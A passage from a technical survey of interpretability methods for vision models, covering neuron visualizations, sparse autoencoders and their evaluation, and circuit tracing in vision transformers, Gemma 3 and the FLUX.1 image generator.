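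Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether this was unfair, since weaker activations might have a different cause from the strongest ones. They found no separate peaks in the neurons' activations and concluded that the harder photographs probably triggered the same kind of behaviour. But superposition can give strong and weak activations different causes without producing separate peaks. A neuron like 4e:55 could respond most to cat faces and a little less to car fronts, with no gap between the two ranges of activation.

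The experiment measured whether people can predict a single neuron's responses from example pictures. The result shows that developers cannot expect neuron-by-neuron reading to become easier as models grow. It doesn't show that large models are beyond understanding, because the experiment assumes that features line up with neurons, as the paper acknowledges.

### What a visualization cannot guarantee

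Participants in the same experiment did worse for all nine models when the examples were synthetic feature visualizations instead of photographs, and they were close to guessing on the harder photographs. A ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input was among the models with the best visualization results, but example photographs were still far more helpful.

Geirhos and colleagues explain why better visualizations would not solve the problem. Suppose an auditor knows the picture that excites a neuron most, the picture that excites it least, and the activations on both, say 10 and 0. The auditor can guess 5 for every other picture and never be wrong by more than 5. They proved that no way of interpreting the two pictures guarantees a smaller error, because another neuron could have the same two extremes and behave differently in between. The auditor cannot even be sure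 whether a new picture's activation will be nearer the maximum or the minimum.

This result describes the worst case, and ordinary neurons need not behave this way, but someone could deliberately build ones that do. The same researchers added units to a ResNet-50 that are inactive on natural pictures but active during visualization. All 512 channels of one layer then produced nearly the same synthetic picture, while the network's accuracy did not change. A company could use this trick to mislead a regulator who relied on visualizations.

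Later researchers have mostly changed the evidence they collect. In the 2024 InceptionV1 study, Gorton sampled photographs from ten levels of activation, so that weak responses count as well as strong ones. In *MICLIP*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that even a complete set of such photographs explains only half of what a neuron does, because strong activation doesn't show how the neuron affects the output. They train a linear map from a layer's activations to CLIP's shared space of images and text. Training moves each mapped activation towards the vectors for the image and for the label the vision model chose, even if that label is wrong. They then label each neuron with the phrase closest to its mapped direction.

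This takes the output into account, but it requires trusting both CLIP's space and the map. Shi and colleagues measure the accuracy of their labels on the final layer, where each neuron's true function is known because it stands for a class. For neurons in the layers in between, nobody knows the true functions. If a neuron has several meanings, a better label also cannot separate them.

### How a TopK autoencoder works

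A sparse autoencoder addresses that problem by replacing the neurons with a longer list of directions. In the toy example, it would be used to recover the three features from the two neurons' activations, without labels for the features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form of the TopK version, which is among the most common.

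Researchers first run the vision model on a large set of pictures and record the activation vector $x$ of one layer, with $d$ numbers. They subtract a learned vector $b$, roughly the typical activation, and multiply the result by an encoder matrix with $m$ rows, where $m$ is usually several times $d$. This gives $m$ scores. The autoencoder keeps the $K$ largest and sets all the others to zero:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,(x-b)\big)$$

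The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation from the few scores that remain:

$$\hat x = b + W_{\text{dec}}\,z = b+\sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k\,w_k$$

Each column $w_k$ of the decoder matrix is a direction in the layer, and the columns together form the *dictionary*. Training adjusts both matrices and $b$ to reduce the squared error

$$\mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$$

averaged over the recorded activations. Older versions have no fixed $K$. They replace negative scores with zero and add a penalty $\lambda\sum_k |z_k|$ to the loss, which pushes most of the scores to zero.

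This loss doesn't measure whether the directions are meaningful. Researchers hope that a short list of active directions can rebuild the activation only if the directions match the features the network uses. In the toy example, an autoencoder could use $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ both as its dictionary and to encode, with $b = 0$ and $K = 1$. A picture with only a car then gives scores of −0.5, 1 and −0.5. The autoencoder keeps only the 1 and rebuilds $x$ exactly, so it has separated the features that the neurons mixed.

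With a dog and a car together, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Even with $K$ raised to 2, the autoencoder rebuilds the activation at half its length, and the squared error is 0.25. A fourth direction, (0.5, 0.87), meaning "dog and car together", would get a score of 1 and rebuild the activation perfectly on its own. If dogs often ride in cars in the training pictures, the loss is lower with this fourth entry, although the network has no such feature. Klotz and colleagues list this merging among the known failures of autoencoders. Others are splitting, where one concept is divided into several narrower ones, and absorption, where a general feature doesn't activate on cases that a more specific one covers.

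### Back to InceptionV1

Gorton applied the older, penalty-based kind of autoencoder to five early layers of InceptionV1. Each dictionary had two to eight times as many directions as there were neurons and was trained on about five billion activations. Most positions in a picture, such as plain background, hardly activate the network, so Gorton sampled strongly activating positions more often.

The curve detectors made a good test because there are gaps between the orientations the known neurons respond to. When Gorton repeated the drawn-curve test on the new features, some closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves at orientations where no neuron did. A list of InceptionV1's curve neurons therefore left out curve features that further work on single neurons would not have revealed.

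Other features clarified neurons that the manual study had left unclear. Researchers had been unable to classify one neuron in an early layer, and the autoencoder split it into features for brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and more complicated edge patterns. Another neuron responded to boundaries with fur on one side, and in its place the dictionary had separate features, a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one.

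The most revealing case was a neuron that responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into a feature for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more with stronger penalties. The double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features grew, which fits the suspicion but also shows that the researcher's choice of penalty affects which features appear. People could judge the result in this case only because they already knew what a curve detector should look like. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents the cases as examples rather than a survey.

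### Dictionaries for large vision encoders

Since 2025, researchers have built much larger dictionaries for *vision encoders*, general-purpose networks whose activations serve many tasks. Besides CLIP, they usually study DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without labels or captions. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) also extended the method to image generators and used the features to steer their output.

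In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (2025), Stevens, Chao and colleagues trained dictionaries of 24,576 features on CLIP and DINOv2. One CLIP feature responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another responds to car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. The DINOv2 feature that best matched the Brazilian pictures responds most strongly to lamps. The researchers conclude that captions taught CLIP cultural knowledge that DINOv2 lacks. This is plausible, but a dictionary can miss a feature that the network has, so failing to find a Brazil feature in DINOv2 is weaker evidence than finding one in CLIP.

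Their main contribution is a way of testing what a feature does. They encode an activation $x$ to get the feature values $f$, change the value they are interested in to get $f'$, decode, and add back the part of $x$ that the autoencoder had failed to rebuild. The missing part cancels out of the comparison:

$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}\,(f'-f)$$

When researchers edit a feature, they add back the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If they change nothing, the model receives exactly its original activation, so any difference in the output comes from the edit and not from the autoencoder's errors. Changing features for bird markings changed the predicted species in the expected direction. In a task that labels each region of a scene, suppressing "sand" or "grass" did not change the labels of the other regions. These results show that the edited direction influences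 the output, which can't be established by looking at the photographs that activate a feature most strongly. The network might still carry the same information elsewhere, including in the part that the researchers added back.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a dictionary of 32,000 features for DINOv2, of which only eight are active for any one image patch. The dictionary recovers more than 88 percent of the variance in the activations. The team used it to show that different tasks rely on different features. Depth estimation uses a fairly compact set, in three families that match cues known from research on human vision. Classification uses a broader range, including "Elsewhere" features, which fire everywhere except on the object. Someone who looked only at the patches where such a feature is strongest would see grass or sky and could easily miss that it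 helps to identify a rabbit.

Researchers have begun to apply sparse autoencoders to DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) automatically generated labels for its features on medical scans. A language model acting as judge ranked the generated label first for 83 of 100 features, compared with 70 of 100 for BiomedParse, a model made for medical images. These figures measure how well the labels fit the images according to a language model, and a radiologist might be stricter.

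### How well people and machines can predict a feature

A good label should let someone predict whether a feature will fire on a new picture. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Activation to Intervention* with a task much like Zimmermann's, but with a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, in place of people. For each of 1,000 features, they chose pairs of pictures that the vision model represents similarly overall but that activate the feature very differently. The language model received some evidence about the feature and had to choose the picture that activated it more.

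They also devised a new kind of evidence. Two features may respond to the same patches of the same birds, one to the presence of a pattern and the other to its density, so the images that activate them most strongly can't distinguish them. The team therefore strengthens or weakens one feature in the activations and uses a separate network to turn the edited activations back into an image. The changes in the image suggest what the feature represents. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for DINOv3.

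| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | CUB birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Pictures with high activation | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| High and low activation | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| High and low, plus edited images | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Written descriptions did worst, which is a problem for anyone who wants to audit a model from a list of named features. On birds and cars, the judge scored only 9 to 13 points above guessing when given a description. Adding pictures that do *not* activate the feature helped most. The edited images added one or two points on birds and cars and slightly reduced the score on ImageNet. Results for SigLIP 2, an encoder that Google trained on pictures with text, were mostly a few points lower. Even with all the evidence, the judge chose wrongly about a quarter of the time.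 The pairs were deliberately difficult, so this error rate doesn't show that features are less predictable than Zimmermann's neurons. But the team left out features that fire often or mainly on backgrounds, and those may be harder to describe.

Klotz and colleagues avoid descriptions and check whether a feature follows a known change in the picture. They used an image editor to produce pairs that differ in one respect, such as a bird whose belly is plain in one picture and striped in the other, and discarded failed edits by hand. Beforehand, they had matched dictionary features to the attributes that human annotators had marked in ordinary photographs. The score is

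$$\text{score}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in the features matched to the added attribute, counting +1 when they switch on and −1 when they switch off, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed attribute. If the "striped" features switch on in 30 percent of pairs and the "plain" ones switch off in 20 percent, the score is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

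They tested dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features on CLIP and DINOv2. For TopK autoencoders trained on CLIP's representations of birds, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, up to about 2,048 features, but their response to actual changes peaked at a smaller size and then dropped sharply. Among thousands of features, it is easier to find one that happens to coincide with stripes in the available photographs without representing them. Moderate sizes gave the best balance between matching annotations and responding to changes. Fel, Wang and colleagues used 32,000 features, and it is not known whether the decline continues at that size. The test also covers only annotated attributes.

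Many studies rely on measures that take less effort, and some of these hardly measure interpretability. Klotz and colleagues computed several of them for trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations. A popular "monosemanticity" score, which measures how much the pictures that activate a feature resemble one another, was nearly the same for all three. The untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones on another measure.

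*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) found similar disagreement in 27 combinations of autoencoder, encoder and dataset. All rebuilt the activations well, recovering about 89 to 99 percent of the variance. A language model then inferred each feature's meaning from captions of image patches and predicted its activation on other patches. The correlation between predicted and actual activations, averaged over features, never exceeded 0.44, and it did not track the monosemanticity score. Captions lose visual detail, so the test itself may explain part of the low correlation. In a small survey on two features, "branches" and "water", the language model predicted the activations better than the average participant did, which suggests that using people instead would not have raised the low scores.

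### What the dictionary leaves out

A circuit made of neurons is part of the network, but a sparse autoencoder is a second model trained to imitate the network's activations. Rudin's objection to such imitations therefore applies more directly to autoencoders than to curve detectors. If an autoencoder recovers 88 percent of the variance, its error is on average about a third as large as the activation's deviation from its mean ($\sqrt{0.12}\approx 0.35$). Researchers can measure this error and add it back, as Stevens and colleagues do, but it remains unexplained.

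The average recovered variance would also hardly change if a dictionary omitted a feature that matters in only one picture out of 10,000. The autoencoder can use only $K$ directions for each activation, and training favors those that reduce the error on many pictures. Learning a hidden fault this rare would reduce the total error very little. A dictionary, like a list of neurons, therefore cannot show that a feature is absent from the network.

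### Dictionaries that change between runs

Training starts from random numbers, and a second run can give a different dictionary for the same network and the same pictures. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured how different. They pair each direction $w_i$ of one dictionary with a direction $w'_{\pi(i)}$ of the other so that the pairs agree as well as possible, and average the cosines:

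$$\text{stability}=\max_{\pi}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cdot w'_{\pi(i)}$$

Identical dictionaries score 1, but TopK autoencoders with 2,000 features scored 0.542 on DINOv2. The researchers suggest that, as a first approximation, this means half the features reappeared and half were new. The average would also be the same if every feature had shifted by 57 degrees, although at least one pair of features in their runs matched almost perfectly. Either way, two auditors who followed the same procedure with different random seeds could report substantially different lists of features.

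Their remedy is to make every direction a weighted average of real activations, plus a small correction. They first condense the activations of the whole dataset into 32,000 typical ones, the rows of a matrix $C$, and then learn only the mixing weights $A$ and the correction $\Lambda$:

$$D = AC+\Lambda$$

The rows of $D$ are the dictionary's directions, and each row of $A$ has no negative entries and adds up to one. This raised stability to 0.927, while recovered variance fell only from 89.5 to 89.3 percent. Older methods for splitting activations into parts were as stable but recovered only 55 to 67 percent of the variance. The published pseudocode starts the mixing weights from the same values every time, so runs that share their typical activations begin with the same dictionary, and some of the agreement between them comes from this shared starting point.

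Agreement between runs doesn't make a dictionary correct, since a method can produce the same error every time. Fel, Lubana and colleagues therefore also tested their method on images whose contents they knew. They made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether some feature could signal the presence of each object. On DINOv2, the stable dictionary was right 94 percent of the time and the TopK one 81 percent. A feature that never fired would score between 56 and 80 percent, depending on the set, so the TopK result looks poor and the improvement is larger than it first appears. However, the collages are much simpler than photographs, and the researchers gave each dictionary exactly as many features as there were objects, a number nobody knows for a real network.

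### Features of the model or of the method

Every sparse autoencoder is built on the assumption that an activation is a sum of a few directions, nearly at right angles to each other, drawn from a long list. It will describe any layer this way, even one that is organised differently. The input it is trained on also matters. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on ordinary activations from DINOv2 and DINOv3 and on a different summary of the same layer, and argues that the second input gives fewer spurious features.

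Fel, Wang and colleagues found several signs in their own 32,000 features that the assumption fails. The directions were further from right angles than the theory predicts, and those that served the same task clustered together. Some pairs pointed in opposite directions, as if the two features were ends of one scale. Within a single picture, the activations of neighbouring tiles formed a smooth, connected set, even after the researchers removed position information. Independent features would not obviously produce such a set.

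They propose instead that an activation is a sum of several blends. A tile might lie close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures, and each of these is a position within a bounded region. Attention heads compute weighted averages and the network adds their outputs, so the architecture could naturally produce this structure. This is a hypothesis, and the team still uses its dictionary as a working baseline. If the hypothesis is right, an autoencoder could cover the region for "rabbit" with several separate directions, and the number of rabbit features in the dictionary would depend on $m$ and $K$ as well as on DINOv2.

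## Tracing features through the layers of a vision transformer

A sparse autoencoder lists the features of one layer, but it doesn't show how the network computes the next layer's features from them. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues could read these links from the weights, because each layer applies the same grids of weights to every picture. In a transformer, attention heads carry information between tiles in a pattern that changes with the picture, so the strength of the link between two features changes too. Researchers therefore trace a transformer's features one picture at a time.

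### Why pictures are harder to trace than sentences

Most tracing methods come from research on language models, which usually uses short prompts. A typical vision transformer processes 197 vectors per image, one for each of 196 patches and one for classification. If each layer has 3,000 features and each can be active at any position, there are about 350 billion possible links between two neighbouring layers.

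Text also makes controlled experiments easy. A researcher can run a language model on a sentence about Mary, run it again with "John" in her place, and patch activations between the two runs, knowing that the inputs differ by one word. Photographs have no units like words, so replacing a dog with a cat changes outlines, fur and shadows across dozens of tiles. In *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou (2026) describes the same mismatch between words, which are discrete symbols, and tiles, which mix continuous signals such as texture and lighting with the identity of the object.

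Gradients are also less reliable. A gradient measures how much the output changes when an activation changes slightly. A single backward pass yields the gradients for all activations, so using them to estimate which features matter takes the least computation of any method. But gradients are noisy in vision transformers, partly because the attention and normalisation steps distort them during that pass.

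### Working backwards from the class score

The *residual replacement model*, presented in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025), gets around these problems mainly by simplifying. The paper covers three ViT-B networks: a classifier trained on ImageNet labels (called ViT below), DINOv2 and CLIP. The researchers trained a TopK autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer and kept dictionaries that left less than 15 percent of the variance unexplained. Each feature becomes a node in a graph, as does each layer's *error term*, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

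The team then scores the link from a feature $u$ in one layer to a feature $d$ in the next. Activation patching would measure this directly, but it would need a new run of the network for every feature tested. *Attribution patching* estimates the result from gradients:

$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\;\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\;(u-u')$$

Here $m$ is the score of the class minus the average score of all classes, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset, used as a neutral value. Suppose a graffiti feature has activation 5 and a median of 0. If each unit of it adds 0.4 to a freight-car feature, and each unit of the freight-car feature adds 0.5 to the class score, the link's importance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 = 1.

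The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from $u$ to $u'$, which it often doesn't. For example, let $d = \max(0,\, 0.5u - 2)$ and $u = 5$, so that $d$ is 0.5. The slope there is 0.5, so the formula predicts that removing $u$ will lower $d$ by 2.5, five times the actual drop of 0.5, since $d$ can't go below 0.

To build a circuit, the team starts at the last layer and picks the $k$ features that matter most for the class score. In the layer below, they pick the $k$ features with the strongest total links to those already chosen, and they repeat this down to the first layer. Earlier methods ranked a feature by its links to everything above it, which can favour features that have little to do with the chosen path.

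The team averages each feature over all positions in the picture, which reduces the 350 billion links in the example above to 9 million. With a shortcut for summing the gradients, the scores for one picture take a few seconds on a single graphics card. The team also corrects the gradients with LibraGrad, an existing method that removes or rescales the backward paths that distort them.

### Labelling 6,600 features by hand

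A circuit can be understood only if its nodes can, so the team annotated 200 features in each layer of the three networks, 6,600 in all, and sorted them into categories such as colour, texture, object and position. They found whole photographs of little use for early layers, where a feature may fire on a single tile, so they also looked at the tiles that activated each feature most.

In a blind test, the researchers rated 640 samples per layer, a random mixture of autoencoder features and ordinary neurons, as interpretable ("yes"), possibly interpretable ("maybe") or not interpretable ("no"). Sixteen students without training in the field did the same. Both groups rated the features clearly more interpretable than the neurons at every layer. Scores were lowest in the middle layers, where some features seemed to represent things like vanishing points or the gap between two objects.

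These ratings measure whether people see a pattern, which is easier than using the pattern to predict a response. When Gu and colleagues tested prediction on other encoders, their judge did poorly with written descriptions. A good name can also mislead. One annotated feature detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lies within one tile, so moving the camera slightly could switch the feature off by shifting the corner across a tile boundary.

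The curve detectors are the best evidence that the method finds real structure, because people already knew what to look for. In the ViT's second layer, the team found features that each respond to curves at one angle and together cover the full circle. They traced a fourth-layer curve detector backwards and found colour contrasts feeding a line detector, lines feeding a simpler curve detector, and lines and curves feeding the fourth-layer detector. InceptionV1 builds its curves in much the same order.

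Other features respond to a tile's position in the image, regardless of its content. In early layers, each one covers a single tile, row or column. These combine into features that cover broader areas, which one circuit uses to detect the left side of an object. That circuit also includes an error term, so part of its mechanism remains unexplained.

### Faithfulness and causality

The team tested its circuits on 1,500 ImageNet pictures. They kept the circuit's features, set everything else to its median, and measured how much of the class score survived:

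$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full})-m(\text{empty})}$$

If the full network scores 10, the empty circuit 2 and the chosen circuit 9, faithfulness is 7/8, or 87.5 percent. *Causality* measures the links inside the circuit. The team switches off the circuit's features in one layer and records the average proportional drop in the circuit's features in later layers. A later feature that falls from 4 to 1.8 has dropped by 55 percent.

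| Method | Faithfulness: ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP | Causality: ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 | 35.6 | 33.9 | 31.1 |
| Neurons, same procedure | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 | – | – | – |
| Cross-layer attribution | 56.3 | 41.3 | 36.7 | 57.2 | 54.8 | 55.1 |
| Residual replacement model | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 | 54.5 | 54.8 | 53.8 |

Much of the gain in faithfulness comes from correcting the gradients. Without that step, faithfulness is 74.2 percent for ViT and 52.2 percent for CLIP.

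The 94.1 percent faithfulness figure is the area under a curve covering circuits of eleven sizes, from no features to every feature, with steps such as 0.1, 1 and 10 percent in between. It therefore isn't the faithfulness of any particular circuit, including those in the paper's diagrams, which have three features per layer. Random circuits reach 27 to 30 percent largely because the biggest ones contain most of the network.

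The team also caps each value at 100 percent. A circuit can score higher than the full network if it leaves out features that count against the class, and with the cap, this counts as a perfect match. This is a gap for safety assurance, because the features that should lower a network's confidence are among those a reviewer most needs to see.

Causality of about 54 percent means that when the circuit's features in one layer are turned off, its later features keep nearly half their activation on average. That remaining activation must come through features outside the circuit or through error terms. The diagram is therefore incomplete, and the "round fruit" feature would often stay at least partly active without the features drawn below it. The figure doesn't mean that half the links are false, because it covers all circuit sizes, including tiny ones that leave most of the network running.

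Cross-layer attribution, a method from work on convolutional networks, picks features for their effect on the following layers. It matches or slightly beats the residual replacement model on causality but is less faithful, preserving much less of the class score. High faithfulness is enough to show which features support a label, but predicting what happens when one of those features fails also requires correct links between features, and the evidence for those links is much weaker.

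### A green apple and a freight car

The paper's main example traces a photograph of a Granny Smith apple through the ViT, with three features per layer. In layers 0 to 5 the circuit consists mostly of features for the colour green. Detectors for round shapes appear in layer 6 and narrow to round fruit by layer 8. In layer 9 a feature appears that fires only for Granny Smiths, and it persists to the end, where it contributes most to the label.

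This is about what one would hope to find. But when the team examined the connections more closely, the error term seemed to play a significant part between layers 8 and 9, where the features for green and round lead to the feature for Granny Smith. The explanation is therefore incomplete at its most important step.

The freight-car circuit is more useful because it exposes the model's reliance on graffiti, which often appears in ImageNet photographs of freight cars. The circuit's freight-car feature draws on three features in the layer below, for wheels, containers and graffiti. The team repeated the exercise for six other classes with known shortcuts, including hummingbirds (bird feeders), koalas (eucalyptus) and rackets (tennis courts and players). For each class, they traced the features in a single picture, identified the misleading one by eye, and switched it off.

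They then compared pictures of the real object with pictures that contained only the shortcut, such as graffiti without a freight car. The picture of the real object got the higher class score in 85.4 percent of pairs before the repair and 90.4 percent after it, while accuracy on ImageNet went from 84.9 to 84.8 percent. SpuFix, which analyses all the training pictures of a class, reaches 91.7 percent, so the repair achieves about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement using one picture per class.

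The result shows that these features have the effect their labels suggest, even on pictures other than the one traced. It is weaker evidence that researchers can use circuits to *discover* shortcuts, because earlier researchers had already listed these shortcuts and the team chose pictures that contained them.

### What the simplifications remove

Averaging over positions discards the spatial arrangement of the image. A photograph with windows above wheels and another with the same features upside down could have identical averages, although the car neuron in InceptionV1 depends on the windows being above the wheels. A feature that counts toward the label in one corner and against it in another can also appear to have no effect. The team acknowledges that some interactions between positions may matter, particularly those with the classification vector.

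The model also bypasses attention heads and MLPs. Their effects enter through the gradients, but a link from "round shape" to "round fruit" doesn't show whether a head moved the information from another tile or an MLP computed it in place. Hufe and colleagues could use Dyslexify to switch off CLIP's ability to read because they knew which heads carried text. They could not have identified those heads from a residual replacement circuit.

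Each circuit also covers only one picture. The team warns that averaging the circuits of a whole class may produce nothing meaningful, since the network can reach the same label by different routes for different pictures. They compared the 100 strongest features per layer for pairs of pictures and found that the features for pictures of the same class became more alike in the later layers. What a reviewer learns about the last steps for one picture may therefore apply to others of its class, but the earlier steps would have to be traced again for new pictures.

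### Putting the MLPs back with transcoders

A *transcoder* opens up one of the omitted parts. An autoencoder rebuilds an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output through a sparse list of features:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x)= W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}+e(x)$$

The last term, $e(x)$, is the transcoder's error. Each feature has a direction it reads from and a direction it writes to, so researchers can follow a signal through the MLP.

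Transcoders can be tested by running the network with them in place of its MLPs and without the error terms. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) did this in CLIP ViT-B/32, using transcoders in which features from earlier layers also contribute to each output. The original network scores 80.4 percent on ImageNet-100. Accuracy was 80.9 percent when transcoders replaced all twelve MLPs for the classification vector alone, but fell to 68.9 percent when they did so for every vector, including those for the image tiles.

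The transcoders captured about 90 percent of the variance in the MLP outputs, so the loss comes from small errors that build up from layer to layer. Replacing only the last five layers caused no loss. The good result for the classification vector is less impressive than it looks, because the original MLPs still processed all the tiles and the attention heads still passed on the results. The transcoders couldn't reproduce the early processing of the tiles, where most of the visual analysis happens. With smaller tiles (ViT-B/16), the same design lost only 3.4 points.

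Language models have a similar problem. Anthropic researchers introduced the full tracing method in 2025 in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, and reported that their replacement model matched the original model's output in about half of cases.

### Following a picture into Gemma 3

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xiong et al., Findings of CVPR 2026) applied the method to Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model that answers questions about pictures. Gemma's vision encoder cuts a picture into 4,096 tiles and condenses them into 256 vectors, which a 34-layer language model reads along with the question. The team trained a transcoder for the MLP in each of those layers, with about 5.6 million features in total.

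For each picture and question, they built an *attribution graph*. They froze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had on that input, which makes the rest of the calculation linear. The contribution of an earlier feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is then

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\; f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)\top}\,J\,f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)}$ the direction it writes to, $f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}$ the direction $t$ reads from, and $J$ a matrix for how the frozen network carries signals between them. The contributions to $t$, error terms included, add up exactly to its input. But freezing the attention means that the graph can show where information travelled without explaining why the heads sent it there.

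The work takes a lot of computing time and manual effort. Training took 60 hours on eight H100 processors, and producing one graph for a simple question takes 20 minutes. Collecting example pictures for the roughly 1,000 features in a graph takes another 20 processor-hours, and people then group the features by hand. Yang and colleagues explain that a few hundred words of text supply hundreds of useful examples, while the 256 vectors of a dull picture may supply no more than a single word would.

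Automatic labelling might reduce the human work. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) give a vision-language model an empty image, activate one feature in its vision encoder, and ask the model what it sees. The explanations improved with larger language models. As in the blank-picture test of CLIP's emotion neurons, the feature is tested without interference from other features, so its label still needs checking on real photographs.

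When Yang and colleagues showed Gemma a hand with six fingers and asked how many there were, it answered five. The traced path runs from the picture through features that combine the look of a hand with the number five to the answer "5". The model gave "6" no more support than unrelated digits. It has features that respond to groups of three objects, but the team found none in this graph that respond to groups of six. The model seems to have recognised a hand and given the usual number of fingers.

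The trace doesn't settle where the error began. The paper's main text attributes it to both the vision encoder, for overemphasising "hand", and the language model, for amplifying this until it outweighed the counting features. The appendix leaves open whether the encoder failed to represent the sixth finger or the language model failed to use that information. A developer needs to know which happened because the two faults need different repairs.

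No graph of this kind could settle the question, because the transcoders cover only the language model. For the encoder, the team relied on maps of where its heads attend, which they say sometimes miss the relevant region. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the encoder's size as about 417 million parameters, several times that of the ViT analyzed with the residual replacement model. It might help to run a simpler experiment, training a small classifier on the 256 vectors to tell five-fingered hands from six-fingered ones. If it succeeded, the encoder would have passed on the evidence.

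### Causal tests on Gemma

Yang and colleagues tested another circuit by intervention. They gave Gemma a picture of Mars with the words "This is the planet", suppressed the middle-layer features for Mars's appearance, and activated features from a matching circuit for Earth. The features in later layers and the answer changed to Earth. This is good evidence that the features control the answer in that example, but the team inspected such results only qualitatively and did not report a success rate over many pictures.

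Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, trained their own transcoders on the same model and used them to find the ten regions of a picture that mattered most for a word in a caption. In the examples they show, deleting those regions lowered the word's probability more than deleting regions chosen with sparse autoencoders.

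As a control, they paired pictures with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" and found that deleting the top regions changed almost nothing. If the model ignores the picture, deleting any region would have little effect, so this part of the control can't distinguish a good method from a bad one. The graphs also showed few links from the picture to the answer, which is stronger evidence for the method.

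They also tested whether the shape of a graph can reveal a hallucination. A simple classifier using five measures, such as path length and how concentrated the activity is, ranked a hallucinated answer as riskier than a correct one 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With a sample of 150 answers, this is weak evidence that the graphs contain useful information, and the classifier is far from accurate enough to detect hallucinations in practice.

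### Larger models and image generators

Gemma-3-4B appears to be the largest visual question-answering model in which anyone has traced features through the layers. Google has since replaced it with Gemma 4, which has new vision encoders with up to 550 million parameters (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) studies models of up to 8 billion parameters, but it attributes their reasoning to parts of the input rather than to internal features. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), *Visual Features Across Modalities* reports that Anthropic's team found a feature that fires for eyes in ASCII art, drawing code and prose. These are all forms of text, so the finding doesn't cover photographs.

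Zhou trained an autoencoder at one layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model. Switching off less than 0.5 percent of the features changed 57 percent of the model's answers. Zhou argues that the features don't combine well, because doubling one set raised accuracy on a test set by 0.4 points, while changing that set and another together lowered it by 1.7 points. But to match the size of the two changes, Zhou multiplied the joint set by 0.5, which weakens the features instead of strengthening them, and that alone might explain the drop in accuracy.

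The most careful experiments so far are on an image generator. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders for 16 of the 57 blocks of FLUX.1, which generates a picture from a written prompt over several steps. FLUX.1 tends to draw a red stop sign when asked for a white one. According to the graph for its "red" feature, this happens because features associated with the words "stop sign" push towards red and outweigh those for "white".

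To test the explanation, the team suppressed the red feature together with three others. They chose the three either from the graph or because they tended to be active at the same time as the red feature. An annotator who didn't know which method had produced a picture judged 240 pictures per condition. The table gives percentages.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
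|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| Red feature only | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Red and three co-active features | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| Red and three from the graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

The graph did better than co-activation at getting the colour right, but the difference was not statistically significant. It also did less damage to the object, although on one prompt, a blue strawberry, it destroyed the object every time. Tracing therefore made the repair more selective than choosing features by co-activation, which takes much less computation. Few studies of circuits in vision include such a comparison.

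Mazur and colleagues also measured how much of a feature's input their pruned graphs explain. Named features account for 84 percent of the input to features on the text side of the generator and 46 percent on the image side, where error terms account for another 30 percent.

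## Finding circuits by cutting connections

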